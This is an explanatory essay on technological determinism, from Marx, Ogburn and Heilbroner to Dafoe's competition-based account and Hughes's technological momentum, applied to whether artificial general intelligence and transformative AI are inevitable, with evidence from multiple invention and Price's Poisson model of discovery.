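# Technological determinism and the foreseeability of transformative AI

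## What does technological determinism claim?

Technological determinism is the view that technical change is largely autonomous, that it largely shapes society, or both. Its claims range from modest (railways changed where people lived) to sweeping (a society's tools determine its institutions). Historians, sociologists and philosophers have argued over these claims for decades, and the argument now recurs in debates about artificial intelligence. Both enthusiasts and opponents of AI often talk as though the technology will arrive on its own schedule and society will have to adjust.

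Most accounts start from a remark by Karl Marx. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), he wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", while the steam-mill gives you "society with the industrial capitalist". Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits the remark with launching the modern debate. The remark is shaky as medieval history. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, cites the historian Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because a central water-mill gave them more scope to exact dues.

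Readers have found two claims in the sentence. The claim about effects holds that a technology, once in use, fixes important features of society, in this case who owns the mill and who works for whom. The claim about direction holds that technologies appear in a roughly fixed order whatever people choose, so steam power had to follow muscle power sooner or later. Marx states only the claim about effects here. A theory of all history based on his words also needs the claim about direction because, as MacKenzie observes, technology can be the "prime mover" of social change only if nothing social drives it in turn.

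The steam-mill shows how someone can accept the claim about direction and reject the claim about effects, or the reverse. An engineer might believe that any people with coal, pumps and good metalwork would eventually have built one, but deny that it had to bring industrial capitalists with it, since a village or a state could have run the same machine. A labour historian might think that mill owners chose steam over other designs because it suited them, though nothing technical forced the choice, but that once the big mills stood, small independent millers could not survive.

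Many sociologists of technology hold a position close to the historian's. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, consider determinism partly true as a theory of society, because technology does affect how people live together. They think it is mistaken as a theory of technology, because it treats technical change as coming from outside society.

### From Marx to Winner

Thorstein Veblen, the American economist often credited with coining the term "technological determinism", argued that machinery influences how people think. He thought that people who work with machines all day lose the habit of explaining events by human-like purposes and learn to look for mechanical causes.

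The sociologist William Ogburn, writing from the 1920s onwards, held both claims, about the direction of technical change and about its effects. He and Dorothy Thomas argued in 1922 that an invention becomes inevitable once its components exist. They suggested, for example, that the steamboat was bound to follow from the boat and the steam engine. Ogburn also proposed that social and cultural institutions trail some years behind technical change, which he called "cultural lag". The economist Robert Heilbroner revived this line of thought in a 1967 paper arguing that inventions follow a fixed sequence.

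Jacques Ellul, a French social theorist, made a stronger claim about direction. His word "technique" covers efficient methods of every kind, including machines, and he said that technique "has become autonomous", in a line Andrew Feenberg quotes in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, gives this a less mystical reading in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He takes Ellul's "self-augmentation" of technique to be the daily work of thousands of scientists and engineers. If any one of them stops, others will carry on. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, similarly said in 1947 that if he and his colleagues suppressed the new field, they would only leave it to the least responsible engineers. Winner adds that this does not make outcomes inevitable in an absolute sense.

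Winner was more interested in the gap between what people intend when they adopt a tool and what then happens to them. He thought the strongest form of determinism rests on two hypotheses about technology's effects: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its social patterns, and that technical change is the most important single source of social change. Few thinkers have openly endorsed them. The anthropologist Leslie White did, describing culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems above it and philosophy on top. Winner lists the usual objections, chiefly that nobody can isolate one cause among so many and that people do choose their tools. He thought these objections were sound but limited, and he warned against using them to end the discussion, since railways, electrification and mass communications clearly did shape modern life.

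### Was Marx a determinist?

Scholars have long disputed whether this line of thought begins with Marx. The dispute centres on his 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, which distinguishes the forces of production from the relations of production. On the usual reading, the forces include labour, tools and raw materials. The relations include who owns the workshop and who works in it for wages. He argues that the relations suit a given stage of the forces, but as the forces grow, the relations start to hold them back, and an era of social revolution begins.

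Shaw (1979), in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, reads the preface literally. He takes Marx's mechanism to be ordinary rationality. People do not willingly give up productive gains, so they change the old property arrangements when these stop them from using their new powers. Marx's example of Rome fits this reading. Rome had large fortunes, developed trade and workers who owned no means of production, yet capitalism did not take root there. Marx attributed this to productive forces that had not advanced far enough.

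Shaw concedes that "productive-force determinism" would be a more exact name, because the productive forces include skill and knowledge, which may be the most important of them. He treats the hand-mill only as a sign of the general level of technology and skill. His answer to whether the productive forces develop autonomously is "a firm yes and no", because people tend to extend their powers, but they always do so inside a particular society, and some societies have stagnated. He also insists that determinism is not fatalism, since workers still have to make the revolution themselves.

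The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the technological reading its most careful form in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Capitalism sped up technical progress, which poses an obvious difficulty for that reading because the relations of production seem to be influencing the productive forces. Cohen responded by treating Marx's explanations as functional. An economic structure exists because it gives the productive forces room to develop, much as birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Capitalism's boost to industry then helps explain why capitalism exists, so it is no longer a counterexample.

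MacKenzie disagrees, basing his case on the long account of machinery in the first volume of *Capital*. In that account, capitalism begins with a change in social relations. Impoverished textile workers become employees of a merchant who owns the materials and the product, often still working at home on the same kinds of wheel and loom as before. Employers later gather workers under one roof and divide the work into small tasks. Marx reports that wire passed through the hands of seventy-two, and sometimes ninety-two, specialised workers to become a needle. Skilled workers could still resist, and employers introduced machines only at this point, partly because machines took over the skill on which that resistance depended.

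Shaw replies that wage labour could precede the factory and still be a response to the productive forces of its own day. This protects the primacy of the forces but gives up any strong form of the claim about direction, since what employers wanted then did much to shape the machines of the industrial revolution. *Capital* makes it hard to read Marx as believing that technology develops by itself. It is much easier to find in his work the idea that a society's productive level limits the institutions it can sustain. MacKenzie also leaves room for this idea, borrowing from the critic Raymond Williams the point that "to determine" can mean to set limits as well as to compel.

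### Hard and soft determinism, and Bimber's three senses

*Does Technology Drive History?*, edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, similarly distinguishes hard from soft determinism. Hard determinism holds that technology leaves no room for choice, while soft determinism holds that it constrains people strongly but shares its influence with economic, political and cultural causes. Stillman notes in *Marx Myths and Legends* that readers have found both kinds in the 1859 preface.

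The stirrup is a standard test of technological determinism. The historian Lynn White traced European feudalism to the stirrup's arrival in the West. A rider with stirrups could strike at full force without falling off, but fighting this way required armour, war horses and long training, so a society that wanted such riders had to support an elite of landed warriors. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup may have had this result among the Franks but had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. A case like that refutes hard determinism. Soft determinism can account for it by adding local conditions: European trade had declined, land had become the only reliable source of wealth, and rulers in some places could seize land and give it to knights. But the softer view therefore predicts less. Unless its defenders specify how tightly technology constrains people, and under what conditions,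 it claims only that technology matters, which nobody disputes.

Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who contributed to Smith and Marx's volume, thought the trouble lay deeper, because writers were using one name for three ideas:

- In the normative sense, technology dominates because people have let standards of efficiency and productivity crowd out ethical and political judgement.
- In the law-like sense, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology together allow only one future course for society, whatever anyone wants.
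- In the sense of unintended consequences, technology escapes control because its effects surprise the people who adopt it.

Bimber reserved the term "technological determinism" for the law-like sense because he read the two words literally. A theory is deterministic only if it holds that events follow from earlier conditions and laws regardless of human wishes, and it is technological only if it holds that technology determines those events. Normative accounts do not qualify because they attribute events to attitudes, which a society could abandon. Accounts of unintended consequences do not qualify because an unintended outcome need not have been inevitable, and because things other than technology, such as wars and tax laws, also have unintended consequences. Bimber concluded that Marx was not a technological determinist by this standard. The definition is clear, but its weakness is that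 it fits hardly anyone, even among the people whose views started the debate.

### How the phrase became a critic's term

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe used "technological determinism" for claims that put greater emphasis on the autonomous and society-shaping tendencies of technology. This makes determinism a matter of degree, so a scholar can be more of a determinist about military technology than about kitchen appliances. Dafoe also argued that determinists and their opponents may each be right at a different scale of analysis, and he proposed that military and economic competition produces the larger-scale pattern.

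He aimed partly to rehabilitate the term "technological determinism", which he wrote that scholars used mainly to dismiss certain kinds of theoretical and empirical claims. He thought that engaging with determinism and respecting it more would improve both the study of technology and people's ability to shape it.

The phrase "technological determinism" has a bad name partly because almost nobody defends the hard version, so applying the label to a rival's argument does much to discredit it. MacKenzie and Wajcman also object on political grounds that people who think technology changes of its own accord ask only how to adapt to it and never how to shape it. Another reason comes from historians. According to Smith, those who look closely at where technologies come from generally conclude that they are social products, open to democratic control.

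Critics still use "technological determinism" as a reproach. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies it to scenarios of AI catastrophe, arguing that they understate how much institutions, interests and meanings shape the technology. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) calls determinism reductionist and finds it throughout computing, in the presumption that a future shaped by AI is inevitable.

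Many critics replace determinism with social constructivism, the view that social groups, interests and meanings decide which technologies people make and in what form. According to Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism*, scholars used to assume that a technology could develop along only one path, and they deduced social consequences from the technology. Constructivists instead look for the actors involved and the alternative designs open to them, usually through detailed histories of single inventions.

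Constructivism prevails among specialists but has had little influence on public debate. G. Pascal Zachary (2026), in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, observes that the US senator Bernie Sanders, like virtually every influential American who speaks about AI, presents it as a force acting on society from outside. Zachary also quotes a later essay by Winner, who accepted that constructivist concepts help historians reconstruct past choices but called them "distinctly impotent" for present ones. The complaint is fair about the future, because proving that an old invention could have taken another form gives little guidance on whether engineers will build a new one.

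### Artificial general intelligence and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term AGI describes a system's capabilities, while transformative AI describes its effect on the world, as plex, Yaakov T and Worley point out in *Transformative AI*.

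Definitions of AGI vary. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, and score AI systems with tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

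Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that AI had already reached AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper found that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported this claim only under a definition based on task performance. The claim failed under definitions based on human psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing human labour. The economic definition also blurs the line between capability and effect by making economic change part of the test for AGI.

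The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to describe the focus of its work on AI. Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides the idea into three levels. AI at the lowest level could bring practically irreversible change to a single domain, such as warfare or education. AI at the next level could bring such change to most important aspects of life, and AI at the highest level could bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The paper uses the word "potential" because nobody can say for certain in advance how much change a given type of system will cause.

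According to the claim about direction, technologies come in a roughly fixed order. If AGI has a place in that order, somebody will eventually build it, whatever governments and laboratories now decide. This does not tell us how AGI would affect wages, wars or elections. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats whether AGI would transform society as a separate question, one that divides people by their views of history as much as by their knowledge of computing. The claim about effects is one answer to that question.

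A person who calls transformative AI inevitable therefore has more to prove. Transformative AI transforms society by definition, but the claim that AGI will do so is a prediction that could fail. Winner recalls that the primitive steam engine Hero of Alexandria built in antiquity was never more than an interesting toy. Narrower systems could also transform society without AGI if they spread widely enough through industry, government and war.

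## What could give technical change a direction of its own?

Anyone who claims that technical change has its own direction must explain why the people who invent, finance and use technologies would follow a fixed order when most of them don't intend to. Writers on determinism have proposed four main causes: later inventions depend on earlier ones, people prefer better tools to worse ones, groups that fall behind lose out to competitors, and large technical systems are hard to redirect.

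### Dependence on earlier technologies

Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that technical development follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He thought a society had to pass through the hand-mill before it could reach the steam-mill, and through electricity before it could reach nuclear power. He limited the claim to the technology of production and to societies that want to develop it.

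Part of his case is that people cannot apply knowledge that nobody has, which is why nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. But knowledge sets only an upper limit, and everyday practice can stay far below it. The hand-mill, for example, required far less knowledge than medieval people had.

Material skill imposes a tighter limit, and Heilbroner's main example was the steam engine. Its builders had to know how steam behaves under pressure and be able to cast large iron cylinders with reasonable accuracy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, who made steam engines in eighteenth-century Britain, struggled to make the piston fit the cylinder. A loose fit lets steam escape and wastes fuel. Unlike Hero's toy, a steam industry had to wait for better metalworking and the beginnings of a machine-tool trade.

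A new machine also has to fit the industries around it, because many suppliers must change their own products before anyone can make it in quantity. Heilbroner described Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century mechanical calculator as "born too soon". Specialised suppliers appear only as a society builds up capital, so a shortage of capital can hold back a technology that engineers already understand.

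People now often call this network of requirements a technology tree. Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to AI in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Researchers understood how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, long before computing was cheap enough for it to have much impact. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so Dafoe thought a much later breakthrough was unlikely too. Dependence on cheap computing sets the earliest possible date in this example, and the number of people with the means and motive to try determines the latest likely date.

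One technology's dependence on another does not by itself provide that motive. Accurate cylinders made the steam engine possible, but people who could make them did not have to build one. Prerequisites also usually allow more than one next step, since a society with good metalwork could turn to better clocks, pumps or guns. Heilbroner's reasons therefore support the claim that some technologies cannot come before others, which is weaker than the claim that technology advances along a single path. He was cautious about the evidence himself, offering cases of simultaneous invention as suggestive and warning that it is easy to mistake a sequence for a chain of causes.

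The order in which knowledge develops also needs explaining. Heilbroner suggested in a footnote that science had developed along roughly parallel lines in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and the post-Renaissance West, though he called this "a very uncertain question". Arab scholars worked from Greek texts and Europeans learned from both, so these are not four independent cases.

Heilbroner set three limits on his theory:

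- Invention is itself a social activity, and some societies pursue it far more than others. Classical China developed great technical skill in some fields but neglected production.
- Inventors respond to incentives. France and then England introduced interchangeable parts, but the system failed to take root in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions.
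- A technology must suit existing institutions. Labour-saving machines attract few buyers where labour is cheap, and slavery has generally discouraged their use.

These limits led Heilbroner to a historical explanation of why technology seems to move by itself. In a market society, nobody decides whether an invention should spread. Firms respond to prices, and most people experience the result as an impersonal force. He expected the same under any socialism devoted to maximising output. He concluded that technological determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which technical change had sped up but public control of it was still rudimentary. On this account, most of the pressure for technical change comes from the economy, while technical requirements determine the order in which it happens.

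### Rational improvement

G. A. Cohen's development thesis holds that the productive forces tend to develop throughout history. Levine and Wright (1980), in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, trace it to three premises. People are at least somewhat rational, so they tend to use whatever means they know of to satisfy pressing wants. They live in scarcity, where few wants can be met without effort. And they are intelligent enough to find ways of improving their situation. Cohen inferred that people will keep improving their productive powers and will rarely go back to worse ones. He allowed for interruptions and argued that even the decline of the Roman Empire did not refute the tendency.

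He needed the development thesis because technology and institutions limit each other. He argued that slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society with computer technology, because workers educated enough to run the computers would revolt and win. But by the same reasoning, a society committed to slavery could not develop computers. According to the thesis, productive power tends to grow. If it does, and institutions have no comparable tendency of their own, the institutions that limit it eventually have to change.

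The standard objection is that individual reasons need not add up to social progress. For example, forty families might all get more grain from their fields if they dug a drainage channel together. But each family might reasonably stay at home, either because it expects the others to dig or because the landlord would take most of the extra grain. If they all stay at home, the channel never gets built, even though every family is rational, intelligent and short of food.

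In 1982, Joshua Cohen denied that rationality, intelligence and scarcity were enough to generate growth. G. A. Cohen and Will Kymlicka replied that people who deal with one another repeatedly may learn to cooperate when growth requires it. In *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, Joshua Cohen accepted that this could happen and that he had overstated his criticism. But he pointed out that the argument now relied on an extra fact about people's circumstances, since scarcity does not guarantee the right kind of repeated dealings.

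Levine and Wright find a similar gap between wanting new institutions and getting them. A class may have good reason to overturn an arrangement that holds back production, yet lack the organisation, ideas and material resources to do it. Racial divisions and segmented labour markets, for instance, can keep workers from acting on a shared interest. G. A. Cohen thought a class able to deliver thriving production would attract allies from the rest of society. Levine and Wright answer that even a strong and lasting interest in change does not guarantee the power to bring it about.

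In G. A. Cohen's own account of early history, growth in productive power depended heavily on institutions. He argued that producers with only a small surplus would not choose to make the sacrifices needed to enlarge it, so a ruling class had to take the surplus and invest it, or at least let others do so. Growth then depends on how the ruling class uses the surplus, and Levine and Wright observe that most class societies before capitalism did little to encourage technical development. The thesis fits the long-run record, in which productive power has risen enormously, but it is little help in predicting how long a society might stagnate.

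It also leaves open how growth will be organised. Joshua Cohen reconstructs Marx's view that, by the end of the Middle Ages, further growth required larger units of production. In England, where peasants held small private plots, the realistic way to create these was to dispossess the peasants and hire them as wage labourers. Marx wrote late in life that Russia might avoid this, because its villages already held land in common and could pool their labour directly. If he was right, the same pressure for larger farms could have produced capitalism in one country and a different economic system in another.

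### Selection by competition

Dafoe's proposal, military-economic adaptationism, explains how whole societies might change even when most of their members would rather not. It works in four steps:

1. A new technology makes new ways of living possible. Groups can still adopt it, ignore it or ban it.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or military power.
3. That group's gains put pressure on its neighbours, through trade, the threat of force or war.
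4. The neighbours adopt the technology too, or they lose resources to groups that have.

After enough rounds, most surviving societies use the technology, whatever their members originally preferred. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition "forces us through".

This mechanism can account for changes that are hard to explain if people simply choose what makes them better off. Dafoe cites evidence that adopting farming probably left the typical person less healthy for a very long time. The spread of farming makes more sense if farming societies could support larger populations and push others off the land.

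Competition can also drive change without actual conflict. A government can imagine losing a war and reform its army beforehand, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel rather than build aeroplanes to see which ones crash. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection". It greatly extends the scope of his theory but, as he acknowledges, also makes the theory harder to test, because a minister who demands new weapons may be responding to a real threat or to an ideology of national greatness.

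#### Free choice and large-scale patterns

A family or workshop can choose its tools for reasons of taste, religion or habit. But a way of living can spread across a continent only if its followers have resources and can withstand rivals. Dafoe describes these as levels of selection, with local choices at the bottom and economic and military competition above them. In his doctoral thesis he put the natural environment higher still, since a society could win its wars and then exhaust its land.

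People can choose freely in each case while competition determines which choices last. Suppose a hundred towns decide for their own reasons whether to build a railway, and the towns without one slowly lose their trade. A historian studying any single council would find personalities, arguments and accidents behind its decision, even though nearly all the towns would have railways a century later.

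Dafoe compares history to water. Wind and falling stones explain the ripples on the surface, while the moon explains the tides, and someone who studied only ripples could easily miss the moon's effect. Constructivists and determinists could likewise each be right at their own scale. Showing that history has large-scale patterns like tides requires evidence, which Dafoe looked for in Japan.

#### Perry's arrival in Japan

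The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan for about 250 years, kept the samurai at the top of a feudal society and wanted little contact with the outside world. Japan had firearms when the period began, and gunsmiths went on making matchlocks in small numbers. Dafoe therefore overstates the decline when he says that the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the craft was forgotten. But Japanese weapons did fall far behind those of Europe and America.

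In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with orders to open Japan to trade. His steamships could move against the wind without sails, and he demonstrated the power of his cannon. He said he would return the next year with more ships to finish the negotiations. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which restored rule in the emperor's name. The new leaders sent people abroad to learn Western industrial methods, and within several decades Japan was strong enough to fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

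The shogunate did have a choice, and its decision held for more than two centuries, until a foreign power had both the means and the desire to override it. As the interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested, the sea had given Japan a respite from outside pressure that a kingdom on the Asian steppe would not have had. Dafoe chose this case because it is unusually clear. Elsewhere, societies often copy neighbours they admire, who tend to be rich and powerful, so it is hard to tell whether they are acting out of admiration or fear. The Japanese case shows that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it does.

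Competition explains why Japan adopted steam power and modern guns after Perry's visit, but not their earlier invention elsewhere. Foreign pressure also did not determine how Japan would be governed afterwards, which Japanese factions fought over among themselves.

#### When competition is weak

The mechanism weakens when a society has few serious rivals. Modern Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so it does not plan its housing around the danger of invasion. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined, but notes that warnings about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics.

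A small advantage also exerts little pressure to change. Britain long kept a patchwork of local electricity suppliers, which suited its tradition of local government. Dafoe points out that Britain could afford this until the extra cost became excessive, and that a crisis brought on by conflict often forces such changes.

Slow returns also weaken the mechanism. If a technology takes fifty years to produce benefits, rivals have little reason to copy it in the meantime, and its costs may leave the first adopter poorer and more vulnerable. A group can even collapse before its better idea starts to help. Competition therefore favours advantages that arrive soon enough to affect the contest, which are not always the largest.

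### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, also made British electricity one of his main subjects. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, he used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of large systems to continue in the direction they have already taken. As *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains, he attributed technology's course to social pressures and constraints as well as to what the science and materials made possible, so he did not think that technology drives itself.

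Hughes's systems include people and organisations as well as machines, so an electricity system has managers, banks, regulators and university departments that train its engineers along with its turbines and cables. *Momentum*, an essay on his theory, describes how such a system becomes hard to redirect. Early technical choices shape the culture of the organisations that run it, which then stop looking at alternatives. Large companies also buy up their suppliers, which brings more of their surroundings under their control. Americans who built remote suburbs around the private car dismantled much of their public transport, and the suburbs are now too spread out for buses and trolleys to serve them well.

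Momentum can guide new inventions as well as preserve old ones. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the example of the gyrocompass. Shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and installed electric motors, and both disturbed the magnetic compass. Better guns made the problem worse, because a small error in a compass reading matters more at long range. Elmer Sperry and other inventors therefore worked on a compass that did not rely on magnetism, with money from an arms race. Nobody had planned this sequence, in which each improvement to the ship created the next problem for inventors to solve.

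But momentum cannot explain how a system got its original direction. According to Hughes, Chicago in the early twentieth century had a single electricity system with a few large power stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 frequencies, so one person could use several kinds of electricity in a day.

Hughes found no technical cause for the difference. Britain had excellent physics, engineering courses comparable with those abroad, and good power station equipment, some of it imported from Germany and the United States. He attributed the difference to laws Parliament had passed since 1882, which kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local authorities, some of them medieval in origin, because a larger system would have escaped local control. Engineers complained that economic considerations alone should set the limits. In the American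 Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes rejects the image of technology as a juggernaut, and the magazine cites his account of how small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years.

Hughes thought that a society can steer a young system much more easily than a mature one. But even a mature system can change course under enough pressure, as Britain's electricity system did when it moved to a national grid. It can also be hard to tell whether a system has lasted because of momentum or because it was better than the alternatives. Dafoe suspects that scholars often exaggerate path dependence, the lasting influence of early and sometimes accidental choices. Some people argue, for example, that electric cars could have prevailed much earlier if manufacturers had invested more in them. Dafoe thinks that in many such cases costs and benefits would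 have led to much the same result anyway. If he is right, some systems that seem to have lasted because of momentum were selected for their advantages.

### Order, speed, form and persistence

The four mechanisms fix different things, and none of them fixes everything that a strong determinist would need.

| Mechanism | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Order, by ruling out some sequences | Whether anyone takes the next step, and which one |
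| Rational improvement | A long-run rise in productive power | Speed, and the technologies and institutions involved |
| Competition | Which technologies spread, and how long others can refuse them | What people invent, and much of how each society organises its use |
| Momentum | Persistence, once a system is large | The system's original form |

The claim that technical change has a direction of its own is most plausible when later technologies depend on earlier ones and people also have a reason to keep inventing. Dependence alone is consistent with a society that stops inventing for a thousand years. Rational improvement or competition can keep people inventing, but only dependence would make them reach one technology before another. Together they suggest that a useful technology will probably appear some time after its prerequisites do, provided that many people can work on it and stand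 to gain soon.

The speed of technical change is much less settled. Missing prerequisites can delay a technology and rivalry can speed it up, but how much each matters varies from case to case. The form a technology first takes is the least settled of all, since London and Chicago built very different systems from much the same science and equipment.

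## Does the record of invention show one path or many?

If technology follows one path, people working independently should keep arriving at the same inventions in much the same order. Historians can check this by studying inventors who did not know of each other's work and civilisations that had no contact. Most of the evidence against a single path comes from detailed histories of particular machines, in which several designs were workable and one prevailed partly because of money, taste or luck.

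### Multiple discovery

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases. For example, at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas based their claim that inventions are inevitable largely on this list, though they thought nobody could know of an invention in advance.

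The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), and so discoveries with a single author are the ones that need explaining. He thought many of these would have been multiples if news of the first success had not stopped other people's work. In *Convergence*, Kevin Kelly (2010) cites the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who wrote that he had dropped a line of research after seeing others take it up. Henry Cavendish left discoveries unpublished in his notebooks, and later scientists made them again.

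This is a good reason to think that lists of multiples are too short. But it also makes Merton's claim hard to test, because he could treat any discovery made only once as a multiple that news of the first discovery had interrupted.

Independence is difficult to establish too. *The physicists philosophy of physics* suggests that half-formed ideas spread through a scientific community as gossip, in casual remarks that nobody recognizes as important until someone ready to use them hears them. Two people who have never met can therefore get the same idea from a third person.

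A list of coincidences also cannot show how common they are. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) tried to measure the rate using a list compiled for another purpose, Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on each. In 105 cases (55%) he found some parallel effort, which could be as little as a description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases (38%) he found more than one success or near-success. The rates differed little between types of invention, and the overall rate changed little over time.

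In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy reviews studies of ordinary research and finds far lower figures. Structural biologists, for instance, deposit their protein models in a shared data bank before publication, so economists can see when two teams have been working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. Among about 6.3 million US patents, at most 1,329 (0.02%) led to a decision about which of two rival applicants had invented something first.

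These figures can all be right, because important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the biology data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy calculates that if an idea's discoverer gives up and somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is between 54% and 67%. If the yearly chance of publication is 10%, that chance falls to 12%. He concludes that ideas people expect to be important have plenty of backup discoverers, while ideas that look important only in hindsight may have none.

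Potter thinks the danger of missing such ideas may be small, since his list includes inventions that few people valued at first and its rate of multiples is still high. But the list includes only inventions that somebody made, so it cannot show how many useful ones everybody missed.

### Telephones, jet engines and aluminium

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, including machines that replace human labour entirely, in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They rely on several famous cases, which are real, but some are better evidence than others.

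Their most striking example is the telephone. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor intended to seek a patent. Potter writes that Bell was a few hours ahead, while Kelly puts Gray three hours ahead. Barnett and colleagues report that Bell's was the fifth entry recorded that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth, but the entries may not have been recorded in the order the papers arrived.

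Whether the two men worked independently matters more. Gray's caveat described a transmitter that used a liquid to vary the current, and Bell used a liquid transmitter when he first sent intelligible speech a few weeks later. A patent examiner later swore that he had shown Bell the caveat. Bell denied it, and the courts upheld his patent. Both men had been working on the same commercial problem, how to send several telegrams along one wire by using different musical tones. This explains why their work converged, though the shared date was probably a coincidence.

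The jet engine is a stronger case. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both had engines running before the Second World War. Barnett and colleagues date both first runs to the spring of 1937, while Potter gives 1939 for Whittle and 1938 for von Ohain. Whittle's engine ran in April 1937, and the 1937 date for von Ohain refers to a demonstration engine fuelled by hydrogen. Whittle had applied for a patent in 1930, so his idea was public before von Ohain started building, though von Ohain said he had begun without knowing of it. Both countries were also rearming, which gave their governments similar reasons to want faster aircraft.

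Aluminium is the clearest of these examples. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently produced the metal by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Both had learned from the same published chemistry, and improved generators had recently made large electric currents affordable. Manufacturers still use the process, which suggests that the chemistry allows few good alternatives.

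### What chance alone would produce

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, thought that luck could explain much of how often people independently make the same discovery. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one at random. Some apples get several hands, some get one, and many get none.

The Poisson distribution describes this situation. If possible discoveries have an average of *m* discoverers each, the share with exactly *k* discoverers is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. Price compared Merton's counts with the figures this formula gives for *m* = 1.

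| Independent discoverers | Cases on Merton's list | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 368 |
| 1 | Not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

Price's model closely fits the number of discoveries made independently by two, three or four people. If the model is right, about 37% of possible discoveries were never made, and 58% of those that were made had only one discoverer. Many discoveries could therefore have been made more than once even if no particular discovery was certain. Someone who argues that calculus was inevitable because both Newton and Leibniz found it is looking only at discoveries that more than one person made.

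The model still allows for eventual discovery, because the average depends on how many people try and for how long. If the men reach up a second time for the same apples, the average rises to two and the untouched share falls to 14%. After five rounds it is below 1%. Multiples can therefore support the claim that a discovery will come sooner or later, provided people keep trying and their chances do not fall.

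Robert Merton (1963) stated a similar condition himself in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many scientists a problem needs. He warned that if funders avoided duplication by paying for only one project on each problem, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

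The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested larger collections of multiples in the late 1970s. He also found that a Poisson distribution fitted well, and he favoured chance over individual genius and the spirit of the times as an explanation. A Poisson distribution arises when many people each have a small chance of success. If a hundred scientists each have a 1% chance of solving a problem, all of them will fail about 37% of the time.

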